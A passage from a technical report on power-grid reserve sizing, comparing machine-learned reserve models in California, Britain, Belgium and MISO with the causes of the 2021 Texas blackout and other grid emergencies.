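E3's RESERVE model is a small neural network with two layers of ten units. It uses 34 inputs, including recent forecasts and their errors, to predict how far net load could depart from California's 15-minute forecast. The old method used extreme errors from roughly the past month, grouped by hour and by weekday or weekend. RESERVE's margins were smaller on average, but 1,000 to 1,500 MW larger whenever the error exceeded 2,500 MW. The largest shortfall fell from 3,353 to 1,705 MW. The reported figures imply that the expected uncovered deviation fell from about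 13 MW to 4 MW.

These are large improvements, but Sun and colleagues trained and tested the model on different parts of a single year, 2019. Their results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a year with different weather or more solar plants. They tested its use in grid operation only in simulations, where it saved 0.3 percent of production costs in 2019 and almost nothing on a 2030 grid with many batteries, which can provide this kind of reserve very cheaply.

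The British models, one for each lead time from one to 24 hours, are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. They predict the combined error in forecasting demand, wind, imports and the availability of other plants. When the learned margin was too small, the shortfall averaged 397 MW and was at most 1,490 MW. The old method's largest shortfall was 4,406 MW, and its average was 744 MW or 774 MW (the report gives both figures). With either average, the expected uncovered deviation fell from about 20 MW to under 2 MW, while the average margin stayed almost the same.

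The comparison probably makes the new models look better than they are, because Evans and colleagues also changed the definition of the error. They chose the test days at random, so the models had often trained on the days just before and after. Even so, shortfalls occurred in 0.43 percent of half-hours, above the target of about 0.3 percent.

NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that the project ended in March 2024 with a dashboard that helps control-room engineers decide on reserves. NESO was putting its method into operation in November 2025. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* describes a follow-up on setting reserves by region, which finished in January 2026. The developer estimates in Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* that live use could save over 300 MW in each half-hour, but the 2022 test showed no such reduction.

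Elia's old method set one reserve amount for the whole year. The new method uses clustering or nearest matches to find past periods whose forecasts resemble tomorrow's, then combines the errors from those periods with simulated failures of power plants and the cable to Britain. De Vos and colleagues also considered neural networks, but a network that predicts only one percentile of the error can't easily be combined with the risk of plant failures, which is large in Belgium. Whatever the estimate, European rules require the reserve to cover at least the largest single failure.

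De Vos and colleagues tested the clustering method on a later year than the training data, which is a fairer test than a random split. In the fifth of periods with the highest estimated need, it raised coverage from 99.86 to 99.89 percent. If each quarter-hour counts as one observation, that is about eight shortfalls instead of ten, and these counts are too small to be convincing. The difference was clearer when they repeated the test with lower coverage targets. They estimated savings of €2.5 million to €3 million a year, before subtracting the cost of about €1 million to build and run the system.

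Elia later used the method. Its *Study on procurement strategies for a dynamic calculation of the FRR means* (2022) states that Elia already set its total reserve need each day based on expected risks. Elia's explanatory note on its operating rules (2023) has an annex on both matching algorithms, and *Dimensioning of balancing capacity*, by the tool's developer N-SIDE, confirms that Elia uses the tool in operation.

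The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in parts of 15 US states and in Manitoba, also uses a learned method in live operation. MISO (2024) reported that it was already using it to set its Short-Term Reserve, which covers uncertainty from 30 minutes to three hours ahead. The model combines errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts with plant failures and changes in imports and exports.

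MISO's model also rates each day's uncertainty as low, medium or high, which affects how much spare capacity MISO schedules. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) describes a change from rating only the peak hour to rating all 24. On March 16, 2026, the peak hour was medium but nine earlier hours were high, so the whole day counted as high. Campbell, who manages this work at MISO, says the model performed well in Winter Storm Enzo. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) reports that MISO is now extending the approach to regulation and to reserve for steep changes in net load.

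### Margins held for many hours

Coverage for each hour doesn't determine coverage for a whole day. The British target, applied to half-hours, allows shortfalls in about 48 of them a year. These could be 48 separate incidents or be concentrated in a few days. Evans and colleagues found that the error in one half-hour very strongly predicted the error in the next, and that many of their largest shortfalls were in adjacent half-hours.

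This persistence affects how much reserve an operator needs to hold all day. Suppose the operator in the example wants a 95 percent chance of avoiding a shortfall for 24 hours. If the error were the same in every hour, 1,645 MW would be enough. If the errors were independent, that margin would cover the whole day only 29 percent of the time, because there would be 24 separate chances of a large error. Reaching 95 percent would then take about 2,860 MW. Real errors fall somewhere between these two cases.

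In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) forecast the power use of a computing cluster with 448 graphics processors and sized a reserve to cover the largest error over the next 24 hours. They assumed that a shortage cost ten times as much as holding reserve, so they aimed for a reserve that would fall short in 10 percent of cases. The correlation between errors in consecutive hours was 0.90.

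Simulating each hour independently gave a reserve of 9.43 kilowatts (kW), which fell short in 3.3 percent of cases. Reordering the simulated values so that they rose and fell together, as past errors had, reduced the reserve to 7.59 kW. Shortfalls rose to 7.6 percent of cases, but total costs fell by 10.6 percent. Over horizons of one and four hours, the savings were 7.4 and 9.1 percent. The exact savings may not apply to a modern data centre, because the cluster drew only 31 kW on average and the data are from 2021, but the reason for them still applies as long as errors persist from one hour to the next.

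These results depend on the hourly forecasts being right. In the same study, another model's 90 percent range covered only 63 percent of outcomes after use of the cluster rose, though a correction based on recent errors restored most of the lost coverage.

When forecast errors persist from hour to hour, an operator can hold less reserve power but needs more energy to sustain it. Over six hours, independent errors in the 1,000 MW example would partly cancel, and about 4,000 megawatt-hours would cover the total with 95 percent probability. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.90 and falls by the same factor with each further hour, the same coverage takes about 9,000 megawatt-hours. Batteries sized to supply 1,645 MW for the one hour that ECRS requires store less than a fifth of that.

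## Texas, February 2021: forecast error and common-mode failure

Most of the sizing methods in the previous section rely on past errors. During one week in February 2021, an arctic front pushed both demand and plant failures in Texas far beyond what ERCOT had planned for. ERCOT shed load for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 MW. The federal inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and that at least 210 people died. Click2Houston's *Timeline* (2022) gives a later toll of 246, which includes deaths from car accidents and fires.

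### The winter plan

Before the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT published scenarios that compared its capacity with possible demand. It expected a peak of 57,699 MW in normal weather. Its extreme forecast was 67,208 MW, with a 10 percent chance that the real peak would be higher. The winter record at the time was 65,750 MW, set in January 2018.

The most reassuring figure was a reserve margin of 49.8 percent. It meant that capacity was about half as large again as the normal peak, after subtracting the demand that some customers had agreed to cut. But that calculation makes no deduction for conventional plants that break down. ERCOT's worst scenario did, and the result was much less comfortable:

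82,513 MW of capacity − 67,208 MW of demand − 13,953 MW of outages = 1,352 MW left

ERCOT treated reserves below 2,300 MW as a sign that it might have to declare an emergency, so its plan showed that a bad winter day could cause one.

ERCOT gave no probability for this scenario. The outage figure was the 95th percentile of expected outages, so outages had a 5 percent chance of being worse. Demand had a 10 percent chance of exceeding its extreme value. If demand and outages were independent, the chance that both would exceed their extreme values would be one in 200. If the same storms caused both, that chance could be as high as one in 20.

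The scenario also assumed ordinary wind. ERCOT considered very low wind, which would remove another 5,279 MW, in a separate scenario, but it did not publish one combining extreme demand, extreme outages and low wind. FERC and NERC calculate that such a scenario would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW.

In its plan, ERCOT based its figure for typical outages, 8,616 MW, on the previous three winters. That period did not include February 2011, when a similar storm forced ERCOT to shed load for more than seven hours.

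### A week of demand forecasts

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on January 28 that mid-February could be as cold as the 2011 storm. The demand forecasts were slower to reflect the cold. On February 8, ERCOT forecast demand of 58,728 MW for 8 a.m. on February 15. Without load shedding, demand at that hour would have been an estimated 75,573 MW. The forecast was therefore too low by 16,845 MW, or 22 percent of the estimated demand.

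Most of this error came from week-ahead temperature forecasts that were too warm. Forecasts of peak demand improved quickly as the storm approached. On February 10, ERCOT's forecast was 9 percent below the estimated peak of 76,819 MW, and on February 12 it was 4 percent below. By February 14 the gap was 0.05 percent, or about 40 MW. Better weather forecasts would not have removed the error if the demand models had badly misjudged how much power Texans use at a given temperature.

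This is an impressive result because the peak was 17 percent above the previous winter record, which put the models outside their usual range. However, the "actual" peak is an estimate, because ERCOT had cut off so many customers that nobody could measure what demand would have been on February 15. If the estimate came from a model similar to the one behind the forecast, both could contain the same error.

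Looking only at the peak also misses errors at other times of day. The forecast of February 14 was still 3,540 MW too low for 8 a.m. That error is larger than the 2,800 MW error in the Wednesday example, but small compared with the loss of supply that followed.

From the week of February 7, ERCOT's staff used different forecast models for different parts of the day instead of relying only on their usual one. At the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator north of Texas, a team that tracks forecast uncertainty warned the control room that the demand forecasts for the following week might be too low.

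### The night of February 15

On the evening of Sunday, February 14, demand reached 69,871 MW, a new winter record and more than ERCOT's extreme forecast. The plants met that demand. As people went to bed, demand fell and reserves recovered, and at 9:58 p.m. ERCOT cancelled its Watch for a capacity shortage.

Plants then began to fail faster, and ERCOT lost another 6,000 MW over about three hours, mostly because equipment froze. The table shows the frequency through the early hours of Monday, using the record in FERC and NERC. The emergency levels are the ones described earlier, though their reserve thresholds were lower in 2021.

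| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | Load shedding ordered, total (MW) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 59.958 | 0 | Level 1 emergency |
| 1:07 | 59.868 | 0 | Level 2 |
| 1:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 | Level 3 |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | 1,000 | Brief recovery |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 | More plants fail |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 | Frequency falling fast |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | 5,000 | Lowest point |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | 8,500 | Recovery begins |
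| 2:02 | Above 60 | 10,500 | Load shedding still taking effect |

The greatest danger began at 1:51, when frequency fell below 59.4 Hz and started nine-minute timers on protective relays at power plants. If frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the generation then running, and probably blacked out the whole grid. Frequency rose above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

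Automatic load shedding might have prevented a collapse, but its first stage would have started only at 59.3 Hz. The lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 Hz, and only about 276 MW of load tripped. Frequency was therefore in a narrow band where the timers at the plants were running but most of the relays that disconnect customers did not trip. If frequency had fallen slightly further, relays would have disconnected about 3,000 MW of demand and probably raised it again. The slower set of relays in ERCOT's current rules, described earlier, covers this situation.

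Manual load shedding worked, but not immediately. Four minutes after ERCOT ordered the 3,000 MW cut at 1:50, total demand on the grid had not fallen. By 2:09 it was almost 7,000 MW lower.

A rapid series of failures caused the crisis, rather than a single huge one. At least 12 generators failed or ran down between 1:44 and 2:01, whereas the N-1 approach gives an operator up to 105 minutes to restore its reserve after a large loss. The machines still running had rotational energy well above ERCOT's minimum, but their governors had little room left to respond. At 1:18, the loss of a plant producing only 133 MW lowered frequency by 0.031 Hz, slightly more than the deviation that ERCOT's desk manual allows in normal operation.

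ERCOT later found that some companies had not promptly updated the reserve figures for their plants, so the count of responsive capacity, which triggers the emergency steps, was less reliable than it appeared.

### How large was the shortage?

The emergency began when demand was about 65,000 MW, less than the extreme winter forecast, so supply failures alone were enough to cause it. Demand then rose through the morning as more plants failed, and by 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding. At the worst hour, forced outages at thermal plants (those that use fuels such as gas and coal) exceeded 26,000 MW, and the shortage was about 28,300 MW.

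Official accounts contain several other large numbers, which are easy to confuse because they count different things:

| Amount (MW) | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 192,818 | Full rated capacity of every plant that had any failure in Texas and neighbouring regions over 13 days |
| 65,622 | Unplanned outages at each region's worst moment, added together |
| 61,305 | Unplanned outages across all the regions at their worst shared moment |
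| 34,000 | Average capacity unavailable in ERCOT over about two days, including plants already out before the storm |
| 20,000 | Most load shedding ordered by ERCOT at one time |

The largest figure uses nameplate capacity, which is what a plant could produce in ideal conditions. A 100 MW wind farm might have an expected output of 20 MW on a winter day. If it freezes, it adds 100 MW to a count of lost nameplate capacity but only 20 MW to a count of lost expected capacity. The ERCOT average of 34,000 MW uses expected capacity, so it is the better guide to how much generation the grid was missing.

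The shortage was also larger than the load shedding because it is the gap between supply and an estimate of what customers would have used. Load shedding counts only the cuts that ERCOT ordered, not the outages caused by ice and fallen lines.

Putting the storm into the formula from the winter plan gives a rough way to separate the causes:

82,513 MW of capacity − 76,819 MW of demand − 34,000 MW of outages = −28,306 MW

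Demand was 9,611 MW higher than in ERCOT's worst scenario and outages were 20,047 MW higher, so about one-third of the unexpected gap came from demand and two-thirds from supply. This calculation almost exactly reproduces the reported shortage, but partly by luck, because it combines an estimated peak with a two-day average of outages, and the two outage figures treat wind differently.

### Common-mode failure

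In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several parts fail together. In Texas that cause was cold, which raised demand for heating, froze equipment at power plants and reduced the supply of gas to plants that had not frozen.

Suppose a grid has 200 plants of 400 MW each, and each has a 10 percent chance of being out of service. If the failures are independent, average outages are 8,000 MW with a standard deviation of about 1,700 MW. Outages of 34,000 MW would be 15 standard deviations above the average, which is effectively impossible. But if a severe storm raises each plant's chance of failure to 40 percent, average outages rise to 32,000 MW, and 34,000 MW would not be unusual. A model that learned the ordinary failure rate from mild winters could be right about every plant's failure rate on a normal day and still give almost no warning of the outages in the storm.

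FERC (2021) attributes 44.2 percent of the outages, reductions in output and failed starts across the affected regions to freezing, and 31.4 percent to fuel problems, most of which involved gas. Another 21 percent had mechanical or electrical causes, but these failures also increased as temperatures fell, so cold probably contributed to many of them. Gas plants made up 58 percent of the units that failed and wind farms 27 percent. Coal, solar and four nuclear units also had problems, so a mix of fuels gave less protection than it might have seemed to.

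The gas system was vulnerable to the same cold. Water and other liquids froze at wells and processing plants, and some producers shut their wells to keep them from freezing. Icy roads made the problem worse. According to FERC and NERC's presentation of the findings, Texas gas production fell by 70.1 percent from its January average. Homes needed more gas for heating just as production fell, and many power plants had gas contracts that did not guarantee delivery.

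Power imported from outside the storm was therefore especially valuable. SPP had an average of 20,000 MW of generation unavailable for more than four days, nearly half of its record winter peak, and ERCOT's outages were a similar share of its own peak. But SPP imported more than 6,000 MW at times, and it shed at most 2,718 MW of load, for a little over four hours in total. Both times SPP shed load, overloaded lines had just cut some of its imports. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW and had to generate almost all the rest inside the freezing area.

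### A perfect forecast or a larger reserve

A perfect demand forecast on February 8 would have given ERCOT more time but not much more power. ERCOT could have used the time to bring plants back from maintenance, but only 3,079 MW was out for planned work that day, about a ninth of the eventual shortage, and ERCOT canceled 75 planned outages even without a perfect forecast.

Earlier warning might have helped more with fuel. February 15 was a public holiday, and gas for the long weekend normally traded on the Friday before. SPP scheduled gas plants earlier than usual so that they could buy fuel for the whole weekend. Plants that waited for daily instructions had fewer options. But buying earlier could not restore gas from frozen wells, and some of the gas bought early would have gone to one plant instead of another.

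By Sunday, ERCOT's forecast of the peak was nearly exact, so perfecting it would have changed very little. Even if the 8 a.m. error of 3,540 MW had been corrected, operators would still have foreseen only about one-eighth of the coming shortage. A forecast of how many plants would fail at the expected temperatures would have been far more useful. With one, ERCOT could have kept its Watch in place on Sunday night, warned the public more strongly and started shedding load before frequency fell so far.

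ERCOT would have needed an enormous reserve to prevent the blackouts. Its minimum responsive reserve was 2,300 MW. Five times that, 11,500 MW, would have covered less than half of the 28,300 MW shortage. The extra plants could also have frozen. In the rough calculation above, about 41 percent of capacity was unavailable. If new plants had failed at the same rate, Texas would have needed about 48,000 MW of them to cover the shortage.

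Buying more reserve sets aside existing capacity and does not immediately add new plants. During a long shortage, keeping another 5,000 MW in reserve means cutting off another 5,000 MW of customer demand. In Texas, the extra reserve would have come from the same frozen fleet. New plants, better protection against cold, or connections to other regions would have added usable supply.

A few thousand extra megawatts of working reserve could have made the first night much safer by reducing the risk of a total collapse, although it could not have kept everyone connected on Monday. Outages rose by about 6,000 MW between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. With that much extra capacity able to respond, operators might have kept the frequency from falling below 59.4 Hz and had time to shed load in smaller steps.

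Reserves were also limited in how long they could last. ERCOT had to shed load for more than 70 hours, while its current ECRS and Non-Spin products must last for one hour and four hours, respectively. Rice University's *February freeze analyzed one year later* (2022) notes that the Texas grid was designed for extreme demand only over relatively short periods. In February 2021, forecast demand stayed at the level of a hot August afternoon for 72 hours. A battery could have helped during the drop in frequency, but after it emptied there might have been no spare power to recharge it.

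### Fallbacks that added to the failure

At 12:15 a.m., ERCOT took its first emergency action, calling on contracted customers to cut about 850 MW of demand within 30 minutes. Such a programme is a sensible fallback if customers can cut their demand safely. But some gas sites had enrolled, and cutting their power could reduce the fuel supply to the plants ERCOT was trying to keep running.

Load shedding created the same problem on a larger scale. Local power companies tried to spare circuits that served critical customers, such as hospitals, but often did not know which gas sites were critical. In the sample that FERC and NERC surveyed, none of the gas production facilities that used grid power had identified themselves as critical before the storm. Only 8 percent of the processing plants and 10 of 32 pipelines reported having critical status for any of their facilities.

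Load shedding cut power to gas sites, which reduced the gas supply to power plants, but the available figures suggest that this feedback was not the main cause of the blackout. Power losses caused 21.5 percent of the decline in gas production, and gas supply problems caused 27.3 percent of plant failures. If the gas-related failures were proportional to the lost gas, about 6 percent of plant failures came from power losses at gas sites. Load shedding would account for only part of that, because ice and fallen lines also cut power to the sites.

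The timing supports this view, since power losses already caused 18 percent of the production decline on February 14, a reporting day that included only part of ERCOT's load shedding. The enrolled sites may have mattered even less. Only one gas production facility in the sample took part in a programme of this kind, and it chose wells with low output and high electricity use. But FERC and NERC could not determine the total effect of load shedding on gas supply, and even a small loss of gas is harmful when a grid has no spare capacity.

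Rotating outages, another fallback, became less effective as the shortage grew. Local companies were supposed to rotate the outages so that no customer stayed without power for long, while avoiding critical circuits and keeping at least 25 percent of load available for automatic relays to disconnect. With so much load already disconnected, there were few other circuits that could be switched off in their place, and many people remained without power for days. Some companies had to cut circuits reserved for the relays, which weakened the last defence against a sudden drop in frequency.

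### Findings and reforms

The federal inquiry found that 81 percent of the failures caused by freezing occurred at temperatures above the plant's stated design limit, where the plant should have been able to run. Wind and freezing rain partly explain this, because they can cool exposed equipment faster than still, dry air at the same temperature. An operator who relied on the stated limits would have greatly overestimated supply.

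Many of the failures involved small, familiar parts. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments, the pipes connected to them and wind turbine blades from ice could have reduced the capacity affected by freezing in ERCOT by 67 percent. The 2011 inquiry had already recommended better preparation for winter, but 26 plants in ERCOT still had no winter preparation plan in 2021. The cold also had precedents. Parts of Texas had been colder on several days in 1983, and Houston's coldest winter on record was in 1989.

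The final report made 28 recommendations. It recommended binding standards requiring plant owners to identify parts vulnerable to cold, protect them, train staff each year and correct problems after a failure. It also recommended designing new plants and modifying old ones for extreme local temperatures, allowing for wind and precipitation, and giving owners a way to recover the cost.

Regulators have adopted parts of this programme. FERC approved a first set of cold-weather standards in August 2021. From April 2023, these required operators to collect information on how much each plant could produce at the low temperatures forecast for its location, including any fuel limits. NERC's later standard, EOP-012, requires owners to keep cold-weather plans for their plants. A Texas law passed in June 2021, Senate Bill 3, requires power plants and critical gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather.

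To keep load shedding from disrupting fuel supply, FERC and NERC recommended that operators identify critical gas sites, keep them out of programmes that cut demand in an emergency, and protect them from manual and automatic load shedding. ERCOT has also raised its emergency thresholds from the 2021 levels of 2,300, 1,750 and 1,430 MW, so operators now act a little earlier.

One recommendation addresses the forecast missing on Sunday night. Before a cold spell, each plant owner would estimate what percentage of the plant's capacity the grid operator can rely on in the forecast weather, given its fuel contracts. The operator would then make its own estimate from experience with the plant and its pipelines, and use that for planning. The second estimate is important because an owner may not know that the plant will freeze at temperatures above its design limit, or that its gas supplier is about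 to lose power.

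## Other grid emergencies compared

Most of the shortage in Texas came from power plants that failed in the cold, and a better demand forecast could not have replaced their output. Grid emergencies elsewhere had other causes, and in two of them nothing was wrong with the demand forecast.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Missing margin | Would a better forecast have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
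| California, August 14–15, 2020 | Planning targets too low for the heat | Rotating outages on two days | Capacity secured in advance | Possibly, if made long before the summer |
| Eastern US, December 2022 (Winter Storm Elliott) | Demand forecasts too low | Over 90,000 MW of generation lost, rolling blackouts | Plants and fuel that work in extreme cold | Only partly |
| Great Britain, August 9, 2019 | Demand about as forecast | 1,878 MW of generation lost, 931 MW of load shed | Fast reserve for linked failures | No |
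| Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025 | Not among the main causes | All load lost, about 31,500 MW | Fast control of voltage | No |
| US data centres, since July 2024 | Sudden, with no time to react | Over 1,000 MW of demand gone in seconds | Ability to absorb a surplus | No |

### California: planning for the wrong conditions

On August 14 and 15, 2020, California's grid operator, CAISO, cut power to customers in rotation during a heat wave across the western United States. CAISO, the state's utility regulator and its energy commission later published a final analysis (CPUC, 2021). In their preliminary analysis, summarised in Troutman Energy Report's *CAISO, CEC and CPUC Conclude Several Factors Caused Mid-August Outages in California* (2020), they attributed the outages to the heat, a shortfall in planning and some practices in the day-ahead market.

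The planning shortfall was a forecast error with a very long lead time. Planning targets set how much capacity power companies must secure in advance, and according to CPUC (2020), those targets had not kept pace with the extreme weather that climate change brings.

The market problem arose a day ahead, when companies that supply customers bid for the power they expect to need. If they bid for too little, the market may schedule too few plants. Some of these companies get their meter data from the large utilities. UCAN, a consumer group, argued in testimony that the data came too late and made the suppliers' forecasts less accurate. The agencies' final analysis also linked more frequent data to better scheduling. Even a good learned forecaster would be less accurate if its latest meter readings were out of date.

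*California's Outages Blamed On Warming Climate* (Sioshansi, 2021) puts less weight on the heat and more on the "duck curve", the shape of net load on a grid with a lot of solar power. Net load is low at midday and climbs steeply as the sun sets. Suppose demand is 45,000 MW at 5 p.m., when solar supplies 8,000 MW, and 42,000 MW at 7 p.m., when solar supplies 1,000 MW. Demand has fallen, but net load has risen from 37,000 to 41,000 MW. A planner who prepares only for the hour of highest demand will be 4,000 MW short two hours later. Both explanations can be right, since heat raises demand in the evening too.

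Of the cases compared here, better forecasting had the best chance of preventing the outages in California. A more accurate forecast on August 13 could have improved the next day's schedule, but neighbouring states were just as hot and had less power to spare. A better estimate of extreme evening net load some years earlier would have helped more, because companies would have had time to build or contract for the capacity.

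### Winter Storm Elliott: two errors with one cause

Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern half of the United States just before Christmas 2022. Unplanned generation losses exceeded 90,000 MW, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Power Magazine reports that these losses were nearly 40 percent higher than those of February 2021 and that the worst conditions came as winter demand peaked. Operators had also underestimated demand.

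In Texas, by contrast, the forecast of peak demand was almost exact by the day before. During Elliott, operators had less power than they had planned for and needed more of it. A reserve calculation can easily underestimate this combination. Suppose errors in demand have a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, plant outages have one of 3,000 MW, and both follow normal distributions. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is:

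√(2,000² + 3,000²) ≈ 3,600 MW

Covering 95 percent of cases then takes about 5,900 MW on top of average outages. If cold makes demand errors and outages perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add up to 5,000 MW, and the required margin rises to about 8,200 MW. The real figure would lie between the two, probably closer to the larger one during a severe storm.

With accurate demand forecasts, operators could have started more plants before the cold arrived. Some of those plants would also have failed, so operators needed a forecast of outages too, as in Texas. The main recommendations in FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) concern equipment and fuel. In FERC's summary, regulators should finish the cold-weather standards identified after the 2021 storm and make the gas supply more reliable. According to Power Magazine,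 Elliott was the fifth winter storm in 11 years to threaten the grid. Five storms are enough to show that plants fail together in the cold, but too few to estimate a high percentile of outages.

### Great Britain: a reserve sized for one loss

At 4:52 p.m. on August 9, 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment correctly cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second. But the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW of output, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, removing another 244 MW, and small generators on local networks disconnected another 150 MW. Frequency then fell fast enough to disconnect roughly 350 MW more of small generation, bringing the total loss to 1,481 MW in about a second.

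On 9 August 2019, the British grid operator, National Grid ESO (now NESO), was holding reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. Its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) lists 1,022 MW of automatic response for the first seconds. This response stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, below the grid's normal 50 Hz. Frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 MW. At 48.8 Hz, relays disconnected 931 MW of demand, cutting off 1.15 million customers. Everyone had power again within 45 minutes, but some trains had shut down automatically below 49 Hz and needed a technician to restart them.

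National Grid ESO's demand forecast of 29,000 MW was about right and played no part in the emergency. The operator considered its margins comfortable. It called the failure of two large plants at once "extremely rare". Those two plants together lost 981 MW, slightly less than the reserve was meant to cover, but the additional loss of small generators pushed the total above that limit.

The loss of the first 150 MW of small generators may well have triggered the loss of the next 350 MW. Many older small generators had relays set to disconnect them when frequency fell at 0.125 Hz per second. Losing 981 MW would have lowered frequency at about 0.117 Hz per second, based on the formula described earlier and the 210 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that National Grid ESO reports. Adding the first 150 MW of small generators raises this to 0.135 Hz per second. These figures are rough, because frequency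 does not fall at quite the same rate everywhere.

*9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, finds that the operator knew about this risk. Its policy was to cover such losses together with those of large plants only when the danger was higher, as in lightning storms, or when it judged this economic. Lightning struck mainland Britain 2,106 times in the two hours before 5 p.m., but the operator still held reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. Ofgem did not find that the operator had broken its rules in a way that contributed to the outage. It identified another possible fault that afternoon, on a pair of lines in the north of England, that would have removed at least 1,600 MW. Bad luck is therefore a weaker explanation, because a fault that operators ordinarily plan for could also have exceeded the reserve.

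The reserve had worked in an earlier event, when the loss was one it was designed to cover. On July 1, 2019, the cable from Belgium tripped while carrying 1,000 MW. Demand and stored energy were similar to those on August 9, and the operator held 1,087 MW of response. Frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz, so the relays did not operate.

Ofgem also criticises a different kind of model, which estimated how much customers' equipment helps slow a fall in frequency. This estimate helped determine how large a loss the grid could take before the small generators disconnected. The operator had fitted the model to eight events from 2016 and 2017, when demand and stored energy were higher, and checked it against later events. Ofgem wanted a much larger and more recent sample, continuous updating and an adequate margin for error.

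### Spain and Portugal: spare power and too much voltage

Before the blackout of April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal had adequate reserves by the usual measures. They had enough to cover the loss of two nuclear units, or about 2,000 MW, according to EPRI (2025). They also had plenty of energy stored in rotating machines.

The problem was voltage, which depends largely on reactive power, the power that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment but delivers no net energy. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, and too much of it raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, so operators have to control it locally.

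ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, reports that Spanish and French operators had damped oscillations, which are repeated swings in power and voltage. Their measures also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada. Another 727 MW followed at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

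Those three losses add up to 2,010 MW, almost exactly what the reserve could cover. Extra megawatts could have replaced the lost energy but would not necessarily have absorbed reactive power. Automatic load shedding also started but could not stop the collapse. It may even have raised the voltage, because cutting off customers reduces the flow on the lines. Spain lost its entire load of 25,638 MW, and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW of its own, according to Digital Substation. By midnight, operators had restored 61 percent of Spanish demand, according to Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2025).

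ENTSO-E found no single root cause of the Iberian blackout. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required, and the rules set no response time. Some plants' protection settings also did not match the requirements. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) emphasises that engineers had overlooked how oscillations and voltage stability affect each other.

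The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* reports the ENTSO-E chair's view that even double the interconnection capacity would not have stopped the blackout. Imports greatly helped the Southwest Power Pool in February 2021, but its problem was a shortage of power rather than excessive voltage.

A better forecast of demand or sunshine would probably have made no difference. A voltage forecast might have helped, but only if it predicted which plants would break the rules and at what voltage each would disconnect. A model fitted to past European blackouts would have had no example to learn from, because this was the first one caused by overvoltage. The warning signs were also easy to miss. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post, reproduces a passage about Europe's official incident scale from the final report. Voltage in Spain was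 more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, by which time the grid had collapsed.

### Data centres that disconnect

Operators in the United States have begun to see sudden losses of demand instead of supply. NERC's work on the problem dates from an incident in July 2024, according to its chief engineer in *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026). In later events, more than 1,000 MW of computing load left the grid within seconds, according to *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026). Such a loss is as large and as fast as a big power plant tripping, but it leaves the grid with a surplus of power.

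Data centres have protective equipment that can switch them to backup power when the grid's voltage drops. If many data centres in one area have similar settings, a single fault on a power line can disconnect them all, a common-mode failure. Operators then have to lower the output of power plants quickly and raise it again when the data centres reconnect.

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It recommends seven actions, including collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with control rooms. Planners should also identify the faults that could make data centres disconnect and tell grid operators how much load would be lost, so that operators can allow for the loss in advance. NERC's *Large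 Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that there is little or no time to respond once a disconnection begins.

The alert does not require companies to take the actions, although Utility Dive's *Reliability* describes them as required. Companies only had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by August 3. NERC had found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

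NERC's planning rules have a gap similar to the one in Britain, where the operator usually left small generators out of its reserve calculation. The rules restrict how much load an ordinary fault may disconnect, but they don't count customers who disconnect themselves. A learned forecaster could predict a data centre's demand perfectly for months and still fail to predict that the centre would disconnect itself during a fault, unless its data included faults or the settings of the protective equipment.

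### Margins that could not be delivered

Some of these grids had useful capacity that was not delivered. In Britain, Ofgem found that providers of the fastest response delivered 17 percent less than they had promised, and those with 30 seconds to respond fell 14 percent short. Full delivery would have provided 1,022 MW, too little to prevent load shedding after a loss of 1,481 MW. The shortfall would also have made little difference in a loss of the planned size, 1,000 MW. When National Grid ESO simulated that loss with the response that providers actually delivered, frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. The operator had assumed some underperformance when it sized the reserve.

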